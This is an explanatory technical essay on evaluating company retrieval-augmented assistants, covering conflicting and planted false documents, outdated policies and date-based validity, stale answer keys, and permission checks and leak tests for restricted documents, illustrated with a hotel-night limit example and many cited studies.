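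A second method is to add invented misinformation. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) did this in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, which introduced RAMDocs, a dataset of 500 questions containing ambiguous names. For example, the question of when Michael Jordan was born has two valid answers, 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor. Each question has one to three valid answers, each supported by one to three documents. For each question, the researchers also added up to two false documents, made by replacing the right answer in a genuine text with a wrong one (1998 in the Jordan example), and up to two irrelevant or low-quality documents.

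A response scores only if it contains every valid answer and no false one. With all the documents in a single prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 32.6%, GPT-4o-mini 25.0% and Qwen2.5 72B 20.6%. Wang and colleagues also gave each document to a separate copy of the model. The copies discussed their answers for up to three rounds, and another step combined the results. This raised the scores to 34.4%, 28.0% and 26.4%, a small gain for many extra model calls. The scores are low partly because a response with two of three valid answers and no false ones earns nothing. A company would find it more useful to count missing and false answers separately, because a false hotel limit does more harm than an incomplete list.

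Replacing a name or date also creates a problem for the answer key, because the documents may not show which version is correct. If one document gives Jordan's birth year as 1963 and another gives 1998, a reader who knows nothing about basketball may have no reason to prefer either. The model can then pass only by guessing or using parametric knowledge. If the test is meant to be answerable from the documents alone, they need to include a reason to distrust the false one, such as an unofficial author or a later correction.

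Contradictions taken from real documents avoid artificial wording but take much more work to collect. Hou and colleagues checked 261 marks that Wikipedia editors had used to flag articles as inconsistent. Only 130 were valid, which shows how often people see a contradiction where none exists. They wrote 253 questions from the valid marks, spending about half an hour on each mark. For example, one passage states that three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse, and another states that only two do.

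In 36% of the cases, finding the contradiction takes some reasoning. For example, one passage gives the number of survivors of the *Lusitania*, while the other gives 1,959 people aboard and 1,195 deaths, so the reader has to subtract to see that the figures disagree. Contradictions planted by editing a document are rarely of this kind. Company documents could easily contain them, for example if one page gives a daily allowance and another a weekly total.

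The five models, all from 2024 or earlier, did badly when the prompt simply gave them two contradictory passages. In a sample of 48 human-graded questions, Llama 3 70B was fully correct on 10.4% and GPT-4 on 6.3%. Most of the other responses gave only one of the two answers or favored one. A prompt that drew attention to possible contradictions raised Llama 3 to 43.8% but GPT-4 only to 10.4%. Llama 3's gain came mainly from obvious contradictions, where its score rose from 13.3% to 60.0%. On contradictions that required reasoning, it rose from 5.9% to 17.6%. Newer models would probably score higher, but a tester should still report results for the two kinds of contradiction separately.

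### Whether repetition outweighs authority

Company document collections contain far more chat messages than official policies. If several colleagues repeat the wrong limit on hotel stays in chat, the search may return four messages that give the limit as seven nights and one policy that gives it as five.

Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the number of documents supporting an answer affects a model's response. They took 200 questions with two valid answers, each supported by one document, and added one to three documents that supported the same false answer. With all the documents in one prompt, the score of Llama 3.3 70B fell by 46%. Another experiment used no false documents, but gave one valid answer up to three supporting documents and the other only one. The score fell by up to 8%, as the model more often left out the answer with less support. Neither experiment varied the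 authority of the sources, so they can't show whether a model would choose a repeated answer over one from a more authoritative source.

Schuster and colleagues tested this more directly. They made 7,440 pairs of contradictory facts about fictional subjects, with both versions equally plausible, and attributed each version to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media account. They measured how the attribution changed the probability a model gave to each answer. Models tend to favour an answer because of where it appears, so every pair was shown in both orders.

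When no claim was repeated, the 13 open models had sensible preferences. Eleven preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts. All of them also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. But repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference. The repetition added no evidence, so a model that weighed sources by reliability should not have changed its answer. Additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

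The models also seldom chose not to answer. When shown two unattributed claims, OLMo-2 32B gave the option "Can't be answered" an average probability of 0.2%, while Qwen2.5 32B, the most cautious model, gave it 59.4%. These figures come from multiple-choice questions and models with at most 72 billion parameters, so larger models that write full replies may behave differently.

A company can run a similar test on its own assistant. Every version of the test includes the official policy and one, two or four chat messages that give the wrong limit. Unrelated travel messages fill the remaining places so that the model always receives the same number of passages. The correct answer is always five nights, and the test measures how many wrong messages it takes to change the model's answer.

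The order of the passages and the position of the claim within each one should vary. In Zhou and colleagues' test, a planted answer misled models more often near the end of a passage (37.0% under the strict instruction) than at the beginning (31.4%) or in the middle (30.3%). The messages should also clearly be copies of one mistake. If four employees independently report that finance paid for seven nights, their reports are new evidence that the written policy no longer matches practice, and an assistant is right to mention it.

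### Finding contradictions before anyone asks

A company can also look for contradictions when someone adds a document. Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab built a system that compares each new passage with up to 30 similar ones already in the collection (*Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026). A language model checks each pair for a conflict. If it finds one, the system holds back the new passage until a person keeps the old text, the new text or both, or writes a replacement.

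The check was tested on 100 documents, each in an original version and a revised version with altered answers in two of its five passages. Of 500 questions, 200 concerned the altered passages. An altered passage reached the model for 85.0% of these 200 questions without the check and 18.0% with it. The check had a much smaller effect on the answers. Accuracy on the 200 questions was 66.5% with only the original documents and 61.0% with both versions. Adding the check raised the latter to 63.5%, but this gain was not statistically significant. The model, GPT-4o-mini, rarely repeated the altered answers even without the check (3.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% with it).

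The drop from 85.0% to 18.0% is also a best case, because the researchers simulated a reviewer who decided every true conflict correctly. The check flagged 173 cases for review from 860 passages, which would be a lot of work for a real employee. Only seven were false alarms, but every document in this collection was paired with one that contradicted it, so an ordinary collection would produce fewer cases and perhaps a larger share of false alarms.

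The same judge found 67.4% of the genuine contradictions in Hou and colleagues' set, including 75.2% of the obvious ones and 53.6% of those that required reasoning. Some pairs would never have reached the judge because their wording was too different, which lowers the expected detection rate to 59.5%. With the altered documents, the judge typically missed pairs that were identical except for one name or number. It identified the difference but classed it as unimportant. Two travel policies that differ only in "five nights" and "eight nights" are this kind of pair. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, so a company that uses a newer one should include such pairs when it tests the check.

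### A chatbot that contradicted its company's own page

An assistant can also contradict a page it links to. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes such a case. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel.

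Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the refund, arguing that the correct information was on its website. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, or why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

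Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case can't count as a known failure of RAG. But a RAG assistant can make the same mistake, and a grader who checked only whether the reply linked to the right page would have passed the chatbot's answer.

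## Documents that are out of date

The newest document in a collection is not always the one that applies. To find the right one, an assistant needs four dates: when someone wrote the document, when its content took effect, when it stopped applying, and when the user is asking. Suppose an employee asks about hotel nights on 1 December 2026, and the knowledge base holds these documents:

| Document | Written | Took effect | Last day in force | Limit |
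|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 travel policy | November 2022 | 1 January 2023 | 31 December 2023 | Eight nights |
| Current travel policy | December 2023 | 1 January 2024 | 31 December 2026 | Five nights |
| Next travel policy | 20 November 2026 | 1 January 2027 | None set | Six nights |
| Slides for new staff | 24 November 2026 | Never an official rule | Never an official rule | Eight nights, copied from the 2023 policy |

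The right answer is five nights, although two of the other documents are newer. An assistant that used the newest document would answer "eight nights" from the slides. If it ignored the slides and used the next newest, it would answer "six nights" from a policy that hasn't taken effect yet. The date of the question determines the answer only when the question names no other period. If the question is about a trip in January, the right answer is six nights.

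Filtering documents by the date they were written can also remove nearly everything useful. *NuggetIndex* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović, 2026) tested this with questions about facts that change over time, such as who holds an office. An ordinary search found 49.7% of the facts needed for the answers, but 0.2% when a filter kept only documents written within 180 days of the date in question. The paper's own system, which stores single facts with the period in which each was true, found 34.3%. It raised the share of facts in the answers that were valid at the time from 84.0% to 93.1%, but its answers contained fewer of the needed facts (11.5%, compared with 14.3% for the ordinary search).

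### How often an outdated document overturns a right answer

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 reversals of official advice or rules: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For example, in 2024 the US Supreme Court ended a doctrine under which courts deferred to federal agencies. Each case has a question, the current answer, the former answer and a short dated document supporting each answer.

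Their first measure, P, is how often an outdated document overturns an answer that the model otherwise gets right:

P = (questions answered correctly without documents but not with the outdated one) ÷ (questions answered correctly without documents)

An unclear answer counts as overturned. Leaving out questions the model couldn't answer anyway isolates the harm done by the document, but it also gives each model its own set of questions.

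The second measure, G, is how far a model's reliance on a document changes when that document expires:

G = (share of old answers while the document is valid) − (share of old answers after it has expired)

If a model gives the old answer to 48 of 50 questions while the documents are valid and to 41 of 50 after they go out of date, G is 0.96 − 0.82 = 0.14, where a perfect score is 1.

The researchers varied the prompt for two small models on the medical questions. These are the values of P:

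| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Document with its year | 37.3% | 30.2% |
| Document labelled "most current" | 60.8% | 34.0% |
| Document with its year, and an instruction to follow it | 74.5% | 66.0% |
| Both the label and the instruction | 76.5% | 66.0% |

The instruction required the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge. A model that gives the old answer is therefore following the prompt, so the higher figures reflect the prompt as much as the model. The first row is better evidence of a fault. These models' prior knowledge included the current answer, but one line of text with an old year on it made them abandon that answer in about a third of cases.

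When given up-to-date documents with the same instruction, the models corrected 97–100% of their wrong answers and kept all of their right ones. Their weakness is therefore that they accept old and new documents alike.

The effect varied by subject. Across four open models given the instruction, outdated documents overturned 66–91% of right answers in medicine, 20–62% in law, 41–54% in platform policy and 17–35% in software. Larger models were not consistently safer. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest rate in medicine and the lowest in software.

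GPT-5.5 lost 74 of its 83 right answers in medicine (89%), but only 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. Ahmed and colleagues don't state which prompt it received. Their behavioural tests all used the same instruction to follow the document, so GPT-5.5 probably received it too. Its 89% should therefore not be compared with the 30% and 37% from the neutral prompt, or taken as the error rate of an ordinary assistant.

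P is of little use for a company's private rules. Models can't answer questions about those rules from training, so an outdated policy has hardly any right answers to overturn. The model can reject the 2023 policy only by using information in the prompt, and G measures whether it does.

### When only the date of asking changes

To measure G, the researchers chose 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old advice stopped applying. Each model saw each old document twice, once with the question dated before the change and once with it dated after. The question, the two answer options and the instructions stayed the same. One version of the prompt contained only the dates, while the other two also stated when the old advice stopped applying, one in a sentence and the other in a small table.

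| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The low scores in the first column may reflect missing information rather than poor reasoning. The dates of the document and the question don't show when the advice changed, and much old advice is still valid. A model could switch answers reliably only if it remembered the change from training. When the end date is stated, the model only has to compare two dates, which the large models did almost perfectly. An analysis of the two large models fits this explanation, because the components that carried the effect of the question's date were also active when the models made ordinary date comparisons or compared plain numbers.

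Companies should therefore record when each rule took effect, when it ended and what replaced it, and include this next to the passage given to the model. For example, the 2023 policy could carry the line "In force from 1 January to 31 December 2023; replaced by the 2024 policy." This may not be enough for a small model, since both small models in the test often ignored a stated end date. It would be safer to remove expired passages before they reach the model.

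A test needs at least two cases for each old document, one dated while the document was in force and one dated afterwards. An assistant that rejects every old document would pass the second case and fail the first. It would also be unable to help an employee who needs the old rules to file a late claim for a trip in 2023.

Asking a model whether a document is current does not replace testing its answers. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When instructed in a separate prompt to follow the document, it abandoned the right answer on 35 of 53 questions, although it had labelled all of those documents as superseded.

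The wording of the test documents also affects the results. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) removed the label "[OUTDATED]" from the old statements in a test, and the accuracy of a RAG system with a reranker fell by 14 points because the system had relied on the label. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) avoids this clue by having a model write each old document as if it were current, so that its date is the only sign of its age. That suits a company whose old files carry no label. If a company stamps "superseded" on its archived policies, the test documents should carry the stamp too, because the assistant will encounter it in use.

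### Ranking newer documents higher

Yadav used 98 pairs of statements to measure the embedding similarity of old and new versions. Pairs with a changed value had an average similarity of 0.812, slightly higher than the 0.800 for pairs that stated the same fact in different words. Changing a value, such as "eight" to "five", alters the wording of a sentence less than rephrasing it does.

An obvious remedy is to give newer documents a higher rank. The reranker that Ahmed and colleagues tested scores each document as follows:

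score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text contains wording about one rule replacing another

The index held one current and two outdated documents per question, and recency ran from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. With correct dates, the reranker lowered P by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in four tests of Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o on law and medicine, but outdated documents still overturned 53% to 61% of right answers. Without dates, the results ranged from an improvement of 4.0 points to a worsening of 1.1 points. With wrong dates, the reranker never chose the current document, so an index should use the documents' own dates, not copy dates.

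Favouring new documents can also push out old ones that are still right. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier and much larger test, with 96,124 questions about facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. When the search did not favour newer pages, the first five results included an outdated page for 88.4% of questions and the right page for 87.1%. Favouring newer pages lowered the first figure to 49.5%, but it also lowered the second to 70.2%.

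Favoring recent documents can improve results for facts that change but worsen them for facts that don't. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scored methods from 0 to 100 on how well they ranked the right passages first. Adding a recency score raised the result from 62.4 to 77.8 on changing facts but lowered it from 60.9 to 40.3 on unchanging ones. A carefully chosen instruction to the reranker scored 77.7 on changing facts and 61.0 on unchanging ones. A test of any such remedy therefore needs to include questions that an old document still answers correctly, such as the year an office opened.

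The same study tested 19 existing rerankers on questions about the present, such as who coaches a football club. Each question came with one right passage and fifty wrong ones, some outdated and others current but without the answer. Of the wrong passages the rerankers placed above the right one, 84.5–98.3% were outdated. That share depends partly on how many of the fifty were outdated, but even the best reranker often ranked an outdated passage first.

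Reranking often leaves both versions in the prompt, so the model still has to choose between them. Ouyang and colleagues gave models the current date and the date each page was last changed, and told them to prefer the most recent information. With the right passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93.0% of questions correctly and 4.3% wrongly. When one outdated passage was added, it answered 80.8% correctly and 14.6% wrongly. Placing the newest passages first raised its accuracy to 88.0%, but lowered Qwen2.5 7B's from 53.7% to 40.8%. Both models date from 2024 and newer ones may behave differently, so developers should test the order of passages with the model they will use.

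### Retiring superseded facts

Another remedy is to remove an old fact from the search as soon as a newer one replaces it. Yadav's MemStrata, a memory system for AI agents, works this way. It breaks a statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "travel policy, hotel limit, eight nights". If a later statement has the same subject and relation but a different value, MemStrata marks the earlier record as ended. Searches for current information then skip that record, but it remains stored for questions about the past.

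Yadav reports results for 90 pairs of old and new statements about software, such as a setting that changes from 1,800 to 3,600 seconds. Accuracy was 95–100% with MemStrata and 20–47% with ordinary RAG, largely because ordinary RAG often abstained. When the prompt required an answer, ordinary RAG's accuracy rose to 63–85%, and it gave the outdated value in 15–40% of cases. MemStrata gave the outdated value in at most 3% of cases.

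The comparison favours MemStrata, because the two statements in each pair carried no dates and were identical except for the value. MemStrata could use their order of arrival, whereas ordinary RAG had no information for choosing between them. A RAG system that printed dates next to its passages would make a fairer comparison. The statements were also unusually tidy, and MemStrata recognised about 97% of the changes in them but only about 44% in a messier set. Company policies, with their exceptions and long paragraphs, are probably closer to the messier set.

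In a follow-up, *When Old Facts Return*, Yadav (2026) tested what happens when an old statement turns up again. MemStrata treated the repeated old value as the latest change, so its accuracy on 130 changes taken from software fixes fell from 98.5% to 10.8%. A rule against reviving retired values restored accuracy to 97.7%. Yadav added this rule after seeing the failure and tested it on the same cases, so the result shows that the rule repairs this fault but not how well it would work elsewhere.

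The rule will also unavoidably give some wrong answers. Suppose the hotel limit goes from eight nights to five, and then a document arrives that gives the limit as eight. A program may have recopied the archive, in which case the limit is still five, or the company may have gone back to eight. The system receives the same sequence of values in both situations, so no method that uses only values and their order can be right in both. The system also needs a record that someone with the authority to change the limit changed it back. A tester should include both situations, with that record present in the second.

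Giving the model a fact's history can also lower its accuracy. A seven-billion-parameter model answered 95.4% of the 130 questions correctly when the context gave only the current value, but 84.6% when the context stated both what the value had been and what it was now. An assistant may reasonably mention an older figure, as the outdated-information category of CONFLICTS allows, but a developer should check that including it in the context doesn't lower accuracy on the current one.

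### When the search finds only the outdated version

Reranking can't help if the current policy is missing from the knowledge base or the search doesn't find it. Ouyang and colleagues found that models gave more wrong answers when the search returned only outdated passages than when it returned neither the old nor the new version. With neither version, the models more often admitted uncertainty. *TEMPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern for questions that need evidence from particular periods. Llama 3 70B scored 77.3 out of 100 without documents, more than with any of the search methods tested, and 80.5 with hand-picked documents. Evidence from the wrong period probably misled the model, though the experiment didn't test this directly.

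The right reply depends on whether the old document gives an end date. If the 2023 policy has one, a good reply would be, "The only hotel limit I found is eight nights, from a policy that ended on 31 December 2023. I found no current limit, so please check with the travel desk." As in the earlier case with a restricted current policy, abstaining also passes and answering only "eight nights" fails. If the policy has a start date but no end date, it may still be in force, so the assistant should give the limit with the policy's start date and say that it could not confirm that the policy still applies.

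Yadav counted an answer as outdated if it contained the old value and not the new one. This simple text check would wrongly count the first of these replies as outdated, because it contains "eight" and not "five". The grader, human or automatic, has to decide whether the reply presents the old value as current.

The assistant's warning that a document is out of date is only a temporary measure until the assistant has the current text. In 40 invented software cases, Yadav gave a model an outdated summary of a program, and it answered none of the questions correctly. With the current code instead, it answered 97.5% correctly. Adding a warning about the old summary to the current code gained only one more correct answer. When a document changes, a company should therefore also withdraw its summaries and answers based on the old version.

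### Overruled law in legal research tools

Court decisions are particularly hard because the text of a decision stays the same when a later court overrules it. The evidence that the decision no longer applies is in another document, which the search may not return.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. Some of these concerned recent changes in the law, according to a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. In one answer, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard from *Casey*, an abortion decision that the US Supreme Court had overruled in *Dobbs* in 2022. Overall, the tools gave false information or wrongly cited a source in 17–33% of their answers. That range covers errors of every kind, so it doesn't show how often the tools relied on overruled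 law.

The results are also old, because the tools date from May 2024, as the legal web journal LLRX notes in *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). A later LLRX article, *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), advises caution for that reason. It also describes *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, a Westlaw tool, apparently after August 2025. The case suggests that lawyers still need to check the output of newer versions, but one brief isn't enough to estimate how often those versions make errors, including errors about overruled law.

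A developer could try to use a model to detect overruled cases when new decisions arrive. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tests this skill by giving a model the text of a decision and asking which earlier case it overruled. A program could use the answer to mark the earlier case as overruled in the index. To test the whole system, a developer could ask a question that the overruled decision appears to answer, first with both decisions in the knowledge base and then with only the older one, marked as overruled.

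### How test sets age

Answer keys go out of date too. When the six-night limit takes effect in January 2027, a test that still has "five nights" in its answer key will mark the right answer wrong. In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) committed to regularly updating the answers to FreshQA, a set of 600 questions that includes some about fast-changing facts and some with false premises. *HoH* updates its answers every month and keeps the earlier ones, marked as outdated. This is more useful than overwriting them, because a grader can then recognise when a system gives an outdated answer.

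Questions can remain answerable after large changes to the documents. *Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) took 203 questions from programmers about LangChain, a software toolkit, and compared copies of ten code collections from October 2024 and October 2025. Over that year, LangChain's own collection shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628, but the newer copies of the ten collections supported all but one of the 640 key facts in the answers, often in different places. LangChain's share of the supporting documents fell from 50.9% to 24.8%, as related projects came to cover more of the same topics.

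A test that stored only the locations of the 2024 documents would have missed this and counted many good search results as wrong. The researchers avoided the problem by having a language model judge the documents again for each copy. With these new judgments, the ranking of 14 search methods changed little. Of the 91 possible pairs of methods, one swapped places when ranked by the share of relevant documents in the first fifty results, and 14 swapped when ranked by how many key facts the first twenty results covered.

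However, the study checked whether documents still supported the old answers, not whether those answers were still right. An outdated page that nobody had deleted would count as support. The hotel question would still appear current under this check in 2027 if the expired policy remained in the archive. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to review the answers, at least for the rules most likely to change.

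To keep old results comparable, a tester can give each answer a validity period instead of replacing it. The answer to the hotel question would then be eight nights for 2023, five for 2024 to 2026 and six from 2027, and the grader would use the one that matches the date in the test case. Each published version of the test should stay fixed, along with its snapshot of the documents, their dates and the access permissions, which can also go out of date. Ahmed and colleagues do this, putting new reversals into later versions and recording the changes in a log.

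Han, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Meets Temporal Graphs*, offer a useful procedure for testing a system when its documents change. They split transcripts of companies' earnings calls into a base collection from 2020 to 2023 and an update from 2024. They then ran the old questions on the base collection, the old questions on the updated collection, and new questions on the updated collection. If scores fall between the first and second runs, the added documents have caused the system to get questions wrong that it used to get right. The third run shows whether the system can use the new material. In the hotel-limit example, the old questions must name their period, as in "How many nights could I claim in 2023?", or the update may change the right answer as well as the system's response.

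## Documents the person asking may not see

An expired travel policy is wrong for every employee, so a company can remove it from the search. The directors' annex, with its limit of ten nights, is current and correct, but only directors may read it, so the documents the assistant uses must depend on who is asking. A test has to check that an engineer learns nothing from the annex and that a director still gets the right answer.

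### Where a system can check permission

A program can check permission at four points between the question and the answer. Where it checks determines how much restricted text the language model receives.

| Point of the check | What reaches the model | What reaches the engineer | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | Only passages the engineer may read | An answer from those passages | Restricted passages in the results; share of the permitted evidence found |
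| After the search, before the prompt | Only permitted passages, if the check also comes before any reranker | An answer from the passages that remain | Restricted passages at each step; number of passages left |
| In the model's instructions | Every retrieved passage, with a rule about who may see what | Whatever the model writes | Disclosures; refusals of permitted requests |
| On the finished answer | Every retrieved passage | The answer, an edited version or a refusal | Restricted facts that get through; permitted answers blocked |

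*Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues for the first option, with fixed permission rules outside the language model. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* cites a study in which access rules inside the database engine cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. Filters that infer permission from language are less reliable. In another study the survey cites, a confidentiality filter's recall fell to 74.35% when users didn't name the project they were asking about.

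A fixed filter still depends on the access list being correct. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, explains that Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but that security experts worry about how much that is. If someone has shared the directors' annex with the whole company by mistake, the filter will let it through, and a test that treats the access list as correct won't detect the mistake. A tester should also sign in as an ordinary employee, ask about salaries or planned redundancies, and have the owners of the returned files confirm that everyone should see them.

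### Filtering after the search

*RAG Authorization*, from the documentation for the open-source permission system OpenFGA, describes two ways to filter search results. A program can check each result against the user's permissions, or it can fetch a list of everything the user may read and discard any results that aren't on it. Either way, only permitted passages go into the prompt.

That seems hard to reconcile with Namboothiri's finding, in the 2026 workshop paper *Authorization-First Retrieval*, that filtering after the search exposed restricted text in 86.1% of queries. The paper is about systems with several agents, and the survey that cites it doesn't specify what received the text. Liu (2026), in *AUDIENCE-BOUND PERSISTENT MEMORY*, summarises Namboothiri's argument as a call to check permission before any learned component. The 86.1% may therefore count queries in which restricted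 passages reached a component such as a reranker before the filter removed them, so it should not be read as the share of queries in which a user saw restricted text.

Liu's own experiment measured what reached the answering model. It concerned a personal assistant that remembers facts from conversations with different people, so that something Alice mentioned in private must not enter the prompt when Bob is present. Liu generated 10,000 conversation histories and compared several ways of searching the assistant's memory:

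| Search method | Prompts with forbidden items | Permitted evidence found in the first five results |
|---|---|---|
| No permission check | 82% | 67.4% |
| Separate memory for each conversation | 0% | 74.0% |
| Search, then filter the first twenty results | 0% | 97.2% |
| Check permission, then search | 0% | 97.2% |

The zeros follow from the design of the filters, so the last column is more informative. Checking permission first did not lower recall compared with filtering afterwards. Both methods found far more permitted evidence than an unfiltered search, in which forbidden facts about other people took up places in the results. On one type of question, the unfiltered search found 97.4% of the permitted evidence with no competing forbidden facts and 61.6% with eight.

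Filtering after the search worked well here because the competing facts never filled all twenty results. If a company has thirty restricted passages about hotels, they could fill all twenty, and filtering them out would leave the engineer with nothing. A tester should measure how many permitted passages remain when restricted ones are common. The 82% is also specific to these histories, which Liu designed to contain competing facts.

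The problem rarely showed in the answers. Without a permission check, only 7 of 9,984 judged answers gave a fact about the wrong person. That count doesn't cover every kind of disclosure, but it is a good reason to inspect the assembled prompts too.

### Rules in the prompt and checks on the answer

The other two options give the model restricted text but aim to keep it out of the reply. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of threats and defences, notes that ordinary permission rules can hardly constrain what a model writes once it has the text.

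*Role-Conditioned Refusals* tested how well models apply permission rules in a prompt. Each model received a question, a description of a database and the user's permissions, and had to write a database query or refuse. On one dataset, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 refused 91.9% of the forbidden requests, but 24.1% of its refusals were wrong. Llama 3.1 8B made fewer mistaken refusals (6.5%) but refused only 57.7% of the forbidden requests.

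A second model call that compared each query with the user's permissions improved this balance. With it, Llama refused 87.6% of the forbidden requests, and 13.4% of its refusals were wrong. However, longer access policies made every approach less reliable. The refusal score (F1) of a two-step system built on GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones. These models are old or small, and newer ones may do better, but a company that puts its access policy in the prompt should test with a policy of realistic length.

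Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025), in *ARBITER*, used a model to check both the question and the finished answer. Their documents described 603 spells from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, and each user could ask only about spells for one type of character. The system should have blocked 261 of the 389 test questions. With Qwen2.5-14B, the results were:

| Check | Forbidden questions blocked | Share of blocks that were right |
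|---|---|---|
| Model checks the question | 60% | 83% |
| Model checks the answer | 87% | 86% |
| Model checks both | 91% | 87% |
| Fixed filter on the documents | 98% | 89% |

The fixed filter did best. Some of its failures occurred because the rules of the game are public and the model answered from what it had learned in training. If the test used invented facts that are hard to guess, a correct answer would suggest a leak instead.

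A check on the answer must also catch restricted facts that the model has reworded. *Protection Is Not One Event* tested a filter that removed every eight-word sequence matching a protected document. The filter eliminated long copied passages, but three questions to Qwen3-8B still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. A grader should therefore look for the facts themselves. The check must also finish before the user sees the first word, so the answer can't be displayed as the model writes it.

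### Changing only the restricted text

Computer security has a strict standard called noninterference, under which secret information must have no effect on anything an unauthorised person can observe. A tester can check for this by making two copies of the knowledge base that differ only in the annex, which sets a limit of ten nights in one and seventeen in the other. An engineer who cannot read the annex asks both copies the same question and should get the same answer. A third copy without the annex tests whether the engineer can tell that it exists.

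The test should also have a director ask the question, and the director's answer must change from ten to seventeen. Otherwise, an assistant that never finds the annex for anyone would pass.

The comparison should cover everything the engineer can see, because restricted information can appear outside the main text of an answer:

| Source of the leak | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Titles | The assistant asks, "Do you mean the travel policy or the directors' annex?" | Change only the annex's title |
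| Citations | The answer is "five nights", but the source list includes the annex | Remove the annex and compare the source lists |
| Counts | "I found three documents on hotel limits", one of them the annex | Add five restricted documents and compare the numbers |
| Caches | The engineer receives a stored answer to a director's question | Have a director ask first, once with each copy |
| Revoked permissions | A former director still gets the annex's limit | Remove the permission, change the annex and ask again |

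Titles and counts need special care when an assistant queries a database. The answer to "How many open orders does Acme have?" is a calculated number, so there is no passage to filter. In *Beyond Document Retrieval*, Ahmed (2026) recommends checking permission before running the query and before offering a list of matching customers to choose from. In a test with 21 questions and invented data, a system with these and other checks had no permission violations, compared with seven for the system without them. When it answered, it was right 90% of the time, the same as the system without the checks.

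A cache should store each answer with the permissions it depends on, and summaries need their own permissions. Liu lets people read a summary only if they may read all of its sources. In eight test cases, this rule kept every summary available to the people entitled to it, whereas a ban on summaries of sources with mixed permissions left none available.

Liu's system also checks permissions again before each call to the model, so a revoked permission stops working at the next call. After revoking a permission, a tester should repeat the question in the same conversation as well as in a new one, because the earlier answer may still be in the conversation history. The embeddings of deleted passages can also stay in an index until someone rebuilds it, according to a finding cited in *Protection Is Not One Event*.

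Restricted documents can affect an answer without entering the prompt. BM25 gives more weight to words that few passages contain. If a company adds hundreds of restricted passages about hotels, BM25 gives "hotel" less weight, and the engineer's permitted passages may appear in a different order. Liu's system stops restricted items from taking places in the results but does not remove this effect. Removing it would require separate word statistics for each group of readers. Many companies could tolerate a small change in order, but testers should know that such a change does not necessarily mean restricted text has leaked.

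If the company allows a notice that a document has been withheld, that notice should disappear when the tester removes the annex, so the test needs to list its disappearance as a permitted difference. The notice should stay the same when the tester changes the limit from ten to seventeen.

### Running the comparison when answers vary

One different answer doesn't prove a leak, because answers vary between identical runs, as they did in Ning's experiment. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation with ten models and 135 pairs of requests. When both requests in a pair looked identical to the model, it carried out only one of them in 10.5% of pairs.

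The tester can avoid much of this problem by comparing the full prompts before looking at any answers. If the engineer's prompts are identical for both copies of the knowledge base, and the model has no search tool, memory or other source of information, the annex can't have influenced the answer. This comparison needs no model calls, so it can cover thousands of questions.

If the prompts differ, or if the model can search for itself, the tester has to compare repeated answers:

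1. Run the question perhaps 30 times with each copy of the knowledge base, in random order and in a new session each time. Clear the cache between runs unless the cache is what the test is about.
2. Record the same features of every answer, such as the number it gives, the sources it cites, and whether it abstains or mentions restricted documents. The grader should not know which copy produced the answer.
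3. Compare the two sets of answers with the differences that chance alone would produce. For example, if 3 of 30 answers with one copy mention special rules for directors, and 12 of 30 do with the other, chance would produce a gap at least that large only about 1.5% of the time.
4. Repeat any question that shows a difference, using new runs. In a test with hundreds of questions, a few will show a gap of this size by chance.

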